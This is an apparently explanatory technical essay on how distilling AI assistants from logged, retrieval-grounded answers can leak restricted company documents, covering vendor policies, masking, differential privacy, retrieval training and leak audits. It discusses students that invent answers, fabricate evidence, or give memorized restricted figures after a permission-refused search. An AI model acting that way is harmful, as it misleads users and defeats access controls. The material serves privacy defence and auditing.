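Most promises to business customers cover the whole conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026, rules out training on business customers' inputs or outputs by default. Anthropic made a similar promise about chats on its commercial plans as of 4 September 2026. As of 28 July 2026, Microsoft excluded Copilot Chat prompts, responses and any work content users added from foundation-model training when users signed in with a work or school account. An undated Microsoft page extends this exclusion to the company data that Microsoft 365 Copilot can access. These exclusions cover an answer that quotes a document, because the answer is an output.

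Google's terms depend on where someone uses Gemini. According to Google's undated *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Gemini inside those apps doesn't train on the user's content or store its output without permission. Google tells business customers in a separate privacy hub, updated on 26 May 2026, that generative AI doesn't change its existing privacy commitments.

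The business promises have exceptions. OpenAI lets organizations opt in to sharing what they send and receive through its API, the interface developers use to run its models in their own software. Anthropic may train on material that a commercial customer reports through its feedback buttons. None of these promises stops Tarnfell from training its own model on its own logs.

Consumer terms are less protective. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft may train on consumer conversations unless the user turns this off, while Anthropic needs the user's permission in most cases, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* The table compares how these companies treat files and connected sources when training is allowed. The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* and the last row from Microsoft's Copilot privacy FAQ. Only the Gemini page is dated, so for the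 others the table gives a day when the wording was online.

| Product | Date | Uploaded files | Connected sources | Answers that quote those sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 21 August 2026 | May use "any content" in the chat | Excludes raw content | Not addressed |
| ChatGPT with Google apps (OpenAI) | 23 November 2026 | May use them | Excludes the data and "derivations" of it | Exempt from the exclusion |
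| Search AI Mode (Google) | 15 April 2026 | May use them, depending on settings | Doesn't train on them directly | Trains on responses, summaries and excerpts |
| Gemini app (Google) | 26 October 2026 | May use them | May use information from them | May use them |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 15 August 2026 | May use them after removing personal data | Excludes email contents | Not addressed for email |

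OpenAI's exclusion looks the broadest because it covers derived data, but it doesn't cover data that ChatGPT includes in its response. If someone asks about a pay table in their Google Drive, the exclusion covers the table but not the sentence in the answer that quotes a pay band from it. Users can avoid this by turning off model training. OpenAI promises not to use their app data once they do, even if it appears in a conversation. It isn't clear how this promise applies if the user then rates the answer.

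Anthropic excludes raw connector content from training data unless someone copies it directly into the conversation. It doesn't say whether Claude quoting a file counts as copying. If quoting doesn't count, the file is excluded, but the quoted text stays in a conversation that Anthropic may use for training.

Google is the most explicit about using text derived from private documents. It trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences from a user's emails and files, and notes that the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* quotes the same policy from a Gemini help page. Google tries to reduce the personal information in this material before training on it.

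As of 1 December 2025, Microsoft's terms ruled out training on the contents of uploaded files but allowed it on conversations about them. By 15 August 2026, they allowed both. If Microsoft applied the older, seemingly stricter rule by deleting the file and keeping the answer, the model would have had to recall any detail that the answer quoted. The newer rule avoids this only if Microsoft keeps the file visible but masked during training. Microsoft's *Privacy controls* covers the version of the app released on 18 August 2026.

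### Demonstrated mechanisms and reported incidents

The canary experiments, which used invented codes, showed that a model can memorize a detail that appears in its training answers but not in its inputs. Under the consumer terms above, some providers may train on answers drawn from private sources. None of these studies or policies reports a real case in which a model learned a restricted document from logged answers and then revealed it to someone without access.

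Such a case would be hard to recognize from the outside, because the apprentice would see the same answer if the search system had the wrong permissions, a memory feature had saved the band from an earlier chat, or the model had guessed correctly by chance.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The most thorough safeguard is to leave out every conversation in which the assistant opened a restricted file. This removes the answer, any summary and the follow-up questions. The developer has to identify these conversations before the export script drops the tool messages, which show which files the assistant opened. This safeguard can also remove a lot of useful data. If each turn independently has a 5% chance of involving a restricted file, it removes about 40% of ten-turn conversations.

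This rule misses restricted text that arrives some other way. The manager might paste the pay band into a new chat to draft a job offer, and no tool call would show where it came from. Memory features can also carry details between chats. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use information from connected Google apps to personalize its responses, so the pay band could come up in a chat where ChatGPT never opened the HR folder.

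Masking keeps more of the data and removes most of the pressure to memorize details that the answer copies. It works less well when the answer gives a detail in a different form, such as the torque converted to foot-pounds.

Sources visible in the training input may also leak in other ways. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small models fine-tuned to produce an output from an input would reveal the inputs. The researchers gave each model the start of a training input and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the remaining text of all the training inputs. The match rate for T5-base rose from 14.0% to 22.3% after training on news summaries and from 1.6% to 8.3% after medical dialogue, but only from 0.08% to 0.15% after reading comprehension. Most of the increase came from matches they classed as low-confidence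 paraphrases. Exact copying rose by 0.65 percentage points for the summaries and not at all for the dialogue. The result is still a reason for caution when an answer summarizes a whole document, because the training target then contains much of the document's content.

A developer who masks the pay table still has to keep it in the training files, where people working on the model might read it. A provider that has promised not to train on raw connector content may be unable to use masking, because the content remains part of the model's input.

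The export script could use access labels to identify which answers to leave out. According to Microsoft's *Enterprise data protection*, Copilot inherits a company's sensitivity labels, such as those that mark files as confidential. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, an article on guidance Microsoft updated on 18 August, mentions limits on these labels for some external data that agents and connectors supply. For this to work on training data, the log would also have to record each answer's label.

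A simple rule is to give each answer the strictest label of any passage in the prompt. Only HR staff and managers could then see the pay-band answer, and Tarnfell would leave it out when training a model for all staff. The rule is too strict if the search returns seven passages, some of them restricted, and the answer uses only a public one. Using only the cited passages' labels would avoid this, but would miss anything the assistant used without citing it. Labels also go out of date. If Tarnfell restricts the pay table a month after the conversation, the old answer keeps its open label unless the system checks the source again before training.

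A model's weights don't label which facts are restricted. If a developer trains a model on both public and restricted answers, they therefore have to apply the strictest access rule to every user, unless they train a separate adapter for each group of users.

Removing personal identifiers can leave a document's private contents in the logs. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details before training, but "Grade 6 runs from 612,000 to 694,000 kroner" contains none of these. Even information about one person can remain, because "the head of the Oslo workshop earns 910,000" identifies someone without a name. Google disconnects chats from user accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic does the same with feedback before using it. This helps hide who asked the question but doesn't change the answer.

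Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The usual method caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total before each update. If D and D′ are training sets that differ in one record, and A(D) is the model that training on D produces, the guarantee for any set S of possible models is

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

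A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose δ is zero, ε is 1, and a model trained without the manager's conversation would give the correct band once in 10,000 attempts. Adding that conversation can raise the rate to at most 2.7 in 10,000.

The guarantee weakens if the same fact appears in several records. With 20 conversations about the band, the factor rises from e to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. To protect the pay table itself, the developer has to treat all the conversations that drew on it as one record. That again requires knowing which conversations did so, and Tarnfell's export script discarded that information.

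## Training the student to request retrieval instead of guessing

A student that can't recall a fact can still lower its loss by learning the form of the answer. Suppose a training question asks for the return code of a failed K4, and the teacher, with the memo in its prompt, answers "7318". Before training, the student gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer that begins "I don't know" and 0.01 to each of the ten digits. After a first digit, it gives each possible next digit 0.1. Its loss on the code is about 11.5 nats. If training teaches it only that the answer to such a question is four digits, it gives each possible first digit a probability of 0.1, and the loss falls to 9.2 nats.

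The student's loss is lower, but its answers are worse. Nine times out of ten, it used to answer that it didn't know. Now it always writes a code, which is wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. It may also learn to write four digits before it learns the correct ones, because every training question about a code pushes it towards writing digits, while only questions about K4 returns push it towards "7318". An employee who writes an invented code on a pump is worse off than one who has to call the manufacturer.

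### How models learn to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this fallback as an intelligent "blind guess". They define it as the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

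D_unf is the set of examples that the model's existing knowledge doesn't help with, and s_i is the target answer or reward for example i. The distribution P is the same for every question, and the researchers predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this by training Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one set per model. In the first set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the correct option was B or C whenever the question was unfamiliar. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

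On open questions, a model trained on true answers to unfamiliar questions invented more answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response instead. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" targets to random questions didn't work, because the model then declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

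Learning unknown facts can also make a model worse at answering questions about facts it already knew, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question using ten different prompts, and took the most likely answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts.

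The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly when the researchers stopped training at its best point, and 25.8% after 50 epochs, when it had memorized the whole training set. On the test facts that the original model knew best, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A linear fit across the runs gave

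$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where k and u are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown examples the model has learned. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but a developer who distills a memo can't rely on that, since the aim is to learn the unknown facts. The study used one model and ordinary fine-tuning, so the figures may not carry over to distillation.

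Gekhman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) that is closer to training on grounded answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on text written either by a pretrained model or by a version with retrieval. The text written with retrieval made the student less factual, possibly because it contained facts the student didn't have.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that a model can also learn falsehoods from its own reasoning. They trained six models with reinforcement learning on questions about long stories and general knowledge. As is common, the reward depended only on the final answer, so a model could write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, still answer the question correctly, and have the whole text reinforced. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained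 a false claim.

The researchers turned false claims from rewarded answers into multiple-choice questions and tested the models throughout training. After training on a claim, the models picked it 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for false claims from questions outside the training set. After training on a claim, they also chose "none of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was an option.

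The models learned a claim about as strongly even when the next sentence retracted it. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the effect by only 0.52 points. The effect was largest for the hardest questions, perhaps because this training method gives larger updates to correct answers when few attempts succeed. A model that picks a false claim from a list wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted, although the probability of writing these claims also rose.

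### What soft targets change

Soft targets don't remove the problem. With forward KL, the student's best guess without the document is the average of the teacher's distributions over the questions the student can't tell apart, as with the vague question about housing bolts. Sampled answers lead to the same average with more noise. The teacher is confident because it has the document, so its confidence doesn't show whether the student can recall the fact. Soft targets help when the teacher is uncertain, for instance because the document is unclear, since the student then learns some of that uncertainty.

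Reverse KL makes the student say "I don't know" slightly more often than forward KL does. Suppose ten documents each contain a code, and each code starts with a different digit. For each document, the teacher gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.90, each of the other nine digits 0.01, and "I don't know" 0.01. If the student can't tell the documents apart, forward KL trains it to give "I don't know" a probability of 0.01. Under reverse KL, the student's optimal distribution is the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to add up to 1, which gives "I don't know" 0.06. The student would still invent a code 94% of the time. These figures follow from the loss functions; the three hallucination studies didn't test distillation with soft targets.

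### Building the training examples

A better target for a fact that the student can't recall is a search request. The developer can build such targets from the same questions as for distillation:

1. Ask the student each question 16 times without the document, in several wordings, and check the answers against the document.
2. If at least 14 answers are correct, use a direct answer as the target.
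3. Otherwise, have the student write a search request, and make the request the target.
4. Run the search with the permissions of the person asking.
5. Add the result to the text, but mask it from the loss. If the result contains the fact, train the student on an answer that uses it. If not, train it on another search or on a statement that it couldn't find the answer.

Asked where to send a K4 that has failed under warranty, the student might answer Bergen six times and the manufacturer ten times. None of these answers is correct, so the target becomes a search for "K4 warranty return". The search returns the memo, and the student trains on the answer "Send it to the Oslo workshop and write return code 7318 on the label." The student can copy the code from the memo, and in the canary experiments models memorized almost nothing of codes they could copy. It should therefore learn to search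 for K4 returns without learning the code.

The first step has to compare the student's answers with the document, not with each other, because a student trained on an older memo might give the same outdated answer, "Bergen", 16 times out of 16. Varying the wording of the questions also matters. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer prompts, they classed as unknown more facts that the model could answer after fine-tuning.

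Labels based on only a few attempts are unreliable. A student that is right 70% of the time has a 26% chance of getting at least seven out of eight answers right, and a 10% chance of getting at least 14 out of 16. Both cutoffs are 87.5%, but fewer questions that need a search pass the cutoff with 16 attempts.

Labels also go out of date. If the developer distills the most popular manuals into the student, some questions about them should switch from search to direct answers, while forgetting may require other questions to switch from direct answers to search. The developer therefore has to repeat the test after any substantial training.

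The developer should also exclude from the training target any guess that the student writes before it searches. Suppose the student writes, "It's probably Bergen, but I should check." The results of Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that training on this sentence could teach the student "Bergen", even though the search then corrects the guess. Starting the target at the search request avoids this risk.

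### When a search is worth its cost

The cutoff for direct answers depends on how good the search is and what it costs. Give the student +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If its chance of being right without a search is p, a direct answer is worth

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

on average. If it's right 90% of the time after a search, and a search costs 0.1, then searching is worth

$$0.9 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.7$$

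A direct answer is better only when 2p − 1 is above 0.7, which means p must be above 0.85. The cutoff of 14 out of 16 is the lowest that meets this condition.

More generally, let q be the accuracy after a search, c the cost of the search, r the reward for a correct answer and w the penalty for a wrong one. The student should answer directly when

$$p > q - \frac{c}{r + w}$$

If sending a pump to the wrong city does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, w is 3 and the cutoff rises to 0.875. If the search often returns the wrong document, as it did for the Reddit posts in Kujanpää and colleagues' tests, q might be only 0.7, and the cutoff falls to 0.65 with the original rewards. A single cutoff for all of a company's documents would therefore cause too many searches in some collections and too few in others.

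The rule needs a third option for questions that neither memory nor search can answer. If "I don't know" scores 0, the student should decline when p is below 0.5 and searching has a negative expected score. With a search penalty of 0.1, searching has a negative expected score when q is below 0.55.

The "I don't know" experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how much the choice of rewards matters. They trained a model on questions about known and unknown facts, in equal numbers. Replacing the training answers for unknown facts with "I don't know" raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer, but it answered only 58.7% of them. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, the average score rises from −0.14 to +0.14.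 If wrong answers also score 0, the average falls from 0.43 to about 0.36.

### Learning from another model's searches

The student can also learn to search by copying a stronger model. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (Polonuer, Vittor et al., 2026) does this for knowledge graphs, which store entities such as drugs or papers and the relations between them. Its system, ARK, lets a model search the text of the whole graph or look up an entity's neighbours. GPT-4.1 used ARK three times on each training question, with up to 6,000 questions per graph. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on these trajectories. The student could read the tool results but was not trained to predict them. The researchers kept every trajectory, even the unsuccessful ones, so they did not need correct answers.

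The table gives the percentage of test questions for which the first retrieved entity was correct.

| Graph | Untrained student | Trained student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping products | 48.0 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Academic papers | 35.1 | 61.7 | 73.4 |
| Biomedicine | 18.4 | 31.9 | 48.2 |

The student nearly matched its teacher on products, where text search is usually enough, but fell well short on biomedicine, where it often has to follow several relations. Training on a tenth of the trajectories produced about half of the total improvement. Training on the full set took about five hours on one GPU.

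ARK always searches, because its output is a list of entities from the graph. A student trained on its trajectories therefore learns how to search, but not whether a search is needed. Unfiltered training also includes failed runs, some of which never looked up an entity's neighbours, while others kept exploring neighbours without finding the answer.

Another weakness of learning when to search by copying a stronger model is that the teacher's searches depend on what the teacher already knows. A teacher that knows the answer might run one quick search to confirm it, and the student would learn to search just as briefly for something it doesn't know.

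In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to create questions that the teacher would find hard to answer from memory. Their system builds each question from a chain of linked entities found on the web. It asks the teacher whether it is familiar with each entity and adds the entity only if the teacher says no. The teachers searched more on these questions. Kimi-K3, for example, averaged 31.0 model turns per question instead of 25.5.

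The researchers trained students on equal numbers of trajectories from the filtered and unfiltered questions, then tested the students on 130 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs after training.

| Teacher | Student | Before training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 2.5 | 33.1 | 41.3 |
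| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 2.5 | 25.9 | 32.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1 | 55.1 | 63.6 |

Filtering improved results in all three comparisons, by 8 to 11 questions each, but the filter is crude. Without any tools, Kimi-K3 answered 57% of the questions that started from an entity it had called unfamiliar, compared with 84% of the others. The students may also have benefited because the filtered questions were harder, not only because the teachers relied less on memory.

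For Tarnfell, the safest teacher would be a model that has never trained on the company's documents. A model already distilled on the memo might search for "Oslo workshop K4 code" because it has retained part of the answer, and the student would then learn to write "Oslo" before it had read the memo. The closed-book test avoids this mismatch because it is run on the student that will do the searching.

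### Rewarding the right number of searches

Reinforcement learning lets the student learn for itself which questions need a search. In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images. The model could look up the image, search the web for text, or answer directly. They masked the retrieved content.

To prepare the training set, the researchers trained a preliminary model and sampled eight attempts at each question. They discarded the question if all eight failed and labeled it search-free if any attempt succeeded without a search. This is a much looser standard than 14 out of 16. A model that is right 10% of the time from memory has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts without searching. The label did less harm than it would have as a training target, because the researchers used it only to balance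 the data. The final set had about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that didn't.

A correct answer scored 1 if the model hadn't searched and less if it had. A wrong answer scored 0 either way. If a searched answer keeps a fraction k of its score, the model does better to answer directly when

$$p > kq$$

The researchers set their penalty factor to 0.1. If that means a 10% deduction, k is 0.9, and with 90% accuracy after a search the cutoff is 0.81. If it means that a searched answer keeps only 10% of its score, the cutoff is 0.09, and almost any guess has a higher expected score than searching. The trained model used 67% of the searches it was allowed, which fits the first reading better.

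The trained model averaged 54.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for the original model when it had to run both searches on every question. The trained model used 88.5% of its allowed searches on a benchmark built from recent news, but only 42.5% on one about more established facts.

When the researchers removed either the search penalty or the balanced data, the model soon used nearly 100% of its searches. Its reward was slightly higher, so the extra searches did not reduce accuracy, but they used more computation. A student trained only on search requests would probably over-search too, looking up even basic facts such as what a warranty is. The direct answers in the training set prevent this only if they are common enough.

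Wu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on about 8,000 of GPT-4o's correct responses to the same kinds of questions, again with the tool results masked. This copy improved less on every benchmark than the one trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. One likely reason is that GPT-4o decided when to search based on its own knowledge, which differs from the smaller model's.

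Under the search penalty, a student earns the most reward by answering correctly from memory, so repeated training on the same questions rewards it for memorizing their answers. In this study, the share of test questions that the model answered correctly without searching went up. The researchers count this as better use of existing knowledge, and on new questions it probably is. But on a fixed set of questions about a company's private pay table, the same reward could lead the student to give the pay band without searching.

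Another problem is that a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, so the student loses nothing by guessing when a search fails. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, a model received +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also scored −3, but increasingly declined when "I don't know" scored 0.

A student can search and still ignore the result. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence fabrication" for reasoning that isn't based on the retrieved text. With GPT-5.6 Sol judging 3-billion-parameter models, the paper reports evidence fabrication in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only correct answers.

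SOAR separates what the student retrieves from what it remembers. Each time the student writes a search request, the system also gives it the same request in a fresh prompt, without the search results or the reasoning so far. The student then sees the retrieved passages and its recollection under separate labels and has to name the source it used. It earns one reward for a correct answer and another if the answer matches the source it named.

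Fabrication fell to about 4%. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose to 41.4%, compared with 38.6% for the best alternative. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.8% and 42.5%. By default, the system checks the source by exact matching, which doesn't show whether the student used the passage or remembered the answer and then found it there.

This arrangement could help a distilled student when a document changes. The student might recall "Oslo" when the retrieved memo has "Trondheim", and it could learn to prefer the memo. The method doesn't save any searches, though, and searches per question rose to about 1.6 during training.

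### When the teacher sees the evidence

Rewards based on the final answer don't show which words of a search request were wrong. *PathRouter* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a teacher that has the correct evidence in its prompt. As in on-policy distillation, the student writes the trajectory and the teacher gives its probabilities for the same tokens. The loss covers the student's reasoning and search requests but not the retrieved text or the final answer.

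PathRouter uses this teacher only when the student's searches have found little of the correct evidence. It also shrinks some of the reinforcement learning updates. If the student answers correctly without having found the evidence, it probably relied on memory or luck, so the method halves the update. If the student finds the evidence but answers wrongly, the method reduces the update to 30% of its original size so that training doesn't discourage a good search.

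The teacher raised the largest student's score by more than 2 points but made little difference to the two smaller students. The table shows average word overlap with the reference answers on six sets of questions.

| Student size | Graph-R1, an earlier method | PathRouter without the teacher | PathRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 40.1 | 43.7 | 43.3 |
| 3 billion | 51.3 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| 7 billion | 57.8 | 60.4 | 62.7 |

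Each student's teacher was a fixed copy of the model that student started from. Giving the smallest student a 7-billion-parameter teacher instead cut its score on one difficult set of questions from 32.7 to 15.8. The teacher also did more harm than good when it supervised every trajectory, including those with good evidence.

The student can still learn facts from the retrieved documents when the final answer is left out of training. Suppose the student has written "Search: K4 warranty return" and could add more words to the request. A teacher with the memo in its prompt might give "Oslo" a high probability because the word appears next to "K4" in the memo. The loss would then train the student to write "Oslo" before any search has returned the memo. Training on reasoning tokens leaves even more room for such leaks, because a teacher with the code in its prompt might favour a sentence that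 includes it. The experiments measured answers and evidence, but didn't test whether facts leaked this way.

A developer could check for such leaks by planting random codes in the evidence and training two students, one with the evidence teacher and one without. The developer could then turn search off and compare how many codes each student can give.

If the codes leak, the developer could give the teacher a description of where the evidence is instead of its text, such as "the answer is in a memo about pump returns". This should still improve the search request. The developer could also remove from the loss any tokens that come from evidence the student hasn't yet seen, but this would remove some of the most useful search terms, because a good request often shares words with the document it is meant to find. The method in the numbered list avoids the problem by having the student write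 its own requests without the document.

R1-Searcher++, another method for training models to search, deliberately trains the model to absorb the knowledge it retrieves so that it can answer later without a search. This saves computation for stable, public facts that people ask about often. But it brings back the problem of the outdated answer for the K4 address, and the search system's permission check no longer covers the pay table's contents once the model has absorbed them.

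### When the search is refused

The apprentice at Tarnfell asks what a grade 6 technician earns. The student correctly sends a search request, and the system returns a message that the apprentice can't open the HR folder. The student's next step depends on whether it was trained on examples of failed searches, which a developer could easily forget to include. If every search in the training set returned a useful document, every search request led to an answer with a figure in it. The experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that the student might then make up a plausible pay band. Those experiments didn't include a search tool, so this is only a prediction.

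The remedy is to run some of the training searches without the necessary permission and make the target "I can't access that information. HR can help you." The student's input has to show that access was denied. Adding such answers at random would probably repeat the failed "I don't know" experiment, in which the model declined regardless of what it knew. The training set should also include searches that find nothing or return irrelevant passages, with a different target response, so that the user knows whether to ask HR or reword the question.

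Rewarding correct answers encourages the student to answer even after its search is refused. Suppose the student learned the pay band from old logs and is right 60% of the time. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0, giving the band scores 0.2 on average, which is better than declining. For restricted information, the developer has to penalize any figure given after a refusal, even a correct one. The closed-book test has to follow the same policy. If the pay table is restricted, the target should be a search request even when the student gets the band right in all 16 attempts.

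A developer could test the trained student by asking the same questions when the search works, when it returns nothing and when it denies the request, then counting correct answers, invented answers and admissions of not knowing separately. Random codes in the restricted documents would again help to distinguish recall from a lucky guess.

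## Detecting whether a restricted corpus has leaked into a model

Suppose Tarnfell has fine-tuned a new assistant on its old logs and wants to know whether the model learned anything from the HR folder. The best test depends on what the auditor has. An auditor who has only the documents can ask the model about them. An auditor who has access to the corpus before training can plant secrets in it. An auditor who has individual training records, or likely candidates, can try membership inference on them. A company that runs the teacher can also mark its outputs and look for the mark in other models.

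### Closed-book questions

The simplest test is to switch off retrieval and ask what a grade 6 technician earns. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned the pay table, because it might have guessed the figure or learned it elsewhere. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models without tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find web facts. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of memorization, since broad general knowledge can lead to the same answers.

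The number of attempts per question also affects the score. If every question were equally hard, a model that was right 14% of the time would get 44.5% of them right at least once in four tries. An auditor who gives the model ten tries at each restricted question and one at each control question will appear to find a leak in almost any model.

A fair test compares two sets of questions before and after training. One set covers facts from the HR folder, and the other covers similar facts that were never in the corpus. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

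| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the HR folder | 12% | 31% |
| Matched facts outside the corpus | 12% | 15% |

Scores rose 19 points on the HR facts and 3 points on the matched facts. The 3-point rise probably comes from practice, so the estimated leak is 16 points. With 200 questions in each set, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 20 questions would be far too few. If Tarnfell no longer has the old model, the auditor can only compare 31% on the HR facts with 15% on the matched facts and assume that the two sets were equally easy to begin with.

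It's hard to find facts that match the restricted ones and that the model can't already know. *LiveBrowseComp* offers one way, using 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the test. They removed widely reported events and answers that might change, and checkers looked for older pages that gave the same information. No model answered more than 2% of these questions without tools. Human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the low scores weren't simply due to harder questions.

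Tarnfell could similarly use HR documents written after its logs end. A new parental leave policy would be safer than next year's pay table, because a model that had learned this year's pay bands could estimate next year's from them. The leak would then raise the control score too, which would hide part of the leak.

The auditor also has to remove the search tool, not just the restricted documents. In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, the models could still search, but the collection no longer contained documents that supported the answers. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and the average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The models apparently abandoned answers they could have given from memory when the search didn't confirm them. A test with the HR folder locked and the search running could therefore miss most of a leak.

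String matching can miss leaked text that a model has reworded. *Extracting alignment data in open models* compared generated text with a model's training data and found at most a tenth as much memorized material with string matching as with embeddings, which compare meaning. In one example, a model reproduced a training question about arithmetic but changed some of the incorrect answer choices. The string similarity was 0.70, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, while the embedding similarity was 0.99.

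An audit of facts should accept any wording around a fact but require the number or name itself to match exactly, because embeddings might treat return code 7381 as a near-perfect match for 7318.

### Planted canaries

An auditor who can plant random canaries before training doesn't have to guess what the model already knew, and can calculate how often a model would rank a canary highly by chance.

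In distillation, though, a canary reaches the student only if the teacher's outputs depend on it. If the auditor adds "Document reference HR-58213" at the foot of the pay table and nobody asks for the reference, the student won't learn it. A better canary is an extra pay grade with a random salary band, with some questions about that grade added to the logs.

Masking can also keep the student from learning a canary. The student should retain little of a canary that the answers copy from a visible source, as in OpenAI's experiments, but details that the assistant converts or calculates could still leak.

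*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains why the auditor should choose the canaries at random. If the auditor draws each code at random from a fixed set of candidates, and the model has learned nothing about it, the code is equally likely to land at any rank. It then has a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%, even if the model assigns higher probability to some candidates than to others.

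An auditor can compare a real pay table with similar documents collected afterwards, but can't be sure how often a model that never trained on the real table would rank it above the others, because it wasn't drawn at random from a known set. The paper therefore rejects ordinary membership inference as proof of training, but accepts tests with random canaries, watermarked training data, and the direct recovery of substantial text from the model.

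Suppose the auditor plants 20 independent canaries and three of them rank in the top 1%. The probability of at least three by chance is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 0.001$$

or about 1 in 1,000. One canary in the top 1% would be weak evidence, since that happens by chance 18% of the time. At least two would happen by chance 1.7% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the 20 codes are independent. The same code placed in 20 documents counts as one canary. The auditor also has to choose the 1% cutoff in advance, because trying 1%, 5% and 10% and reporting the most striking result would produce more false alarms than the formula gives.

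The same numbers can check a claim of differential privacy. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) relates canary tests to membership inference and its two error measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that a test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that it flags. If δ is zero, differential privacy guarantees that

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \leq e^{\varepsilon}$$

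In the example, the test flagged 3 of the 20 canaries, or 15%, compared with the 1% expected by chance. A ratio of 15 is possible only if ε is at least 2.7. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 4.2%, but that would still require an ε of at least 1.4. If Tarnfell's developer had promised an ε of 1 and each canary appeared in only one record, the result would contradict the promise.

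An auditor needs the model's probabilities to rank a code. If the assistant returns only text, the auditor has to ask for the code and see whether the model writes it. This test misses codes that the model ranks highly but doesn't produce.

### Membership inference on distilled models

Often nobody planted markers, but the auditor has some of the questions and answers that might have gone into training. Membership inference looks for signs that a model behaves differently on these records than on ones it never trained on.

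Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation protects some records very little against such tests. It had seemed like a defence because the student never sees the teacher's training data. They trained teachers on private data and students on the teachers' predictions for other inputs. To test a record, they trained many additional models, some with the record in the teacher's data and some without, and checked which group the student resembled.

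The test's average success rate fell after distillation, but the worst cases barely improved. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, its accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the records. The researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a private image of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using predictions on ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds, and the others had similar red colours.

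The leak was stronger when the student's inputs included near-duplicates of the private records. Context distillation usually resembles this case, because its training questions are about the private document.

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation in which each record paired a question with a reference answer that only the teacher saw.

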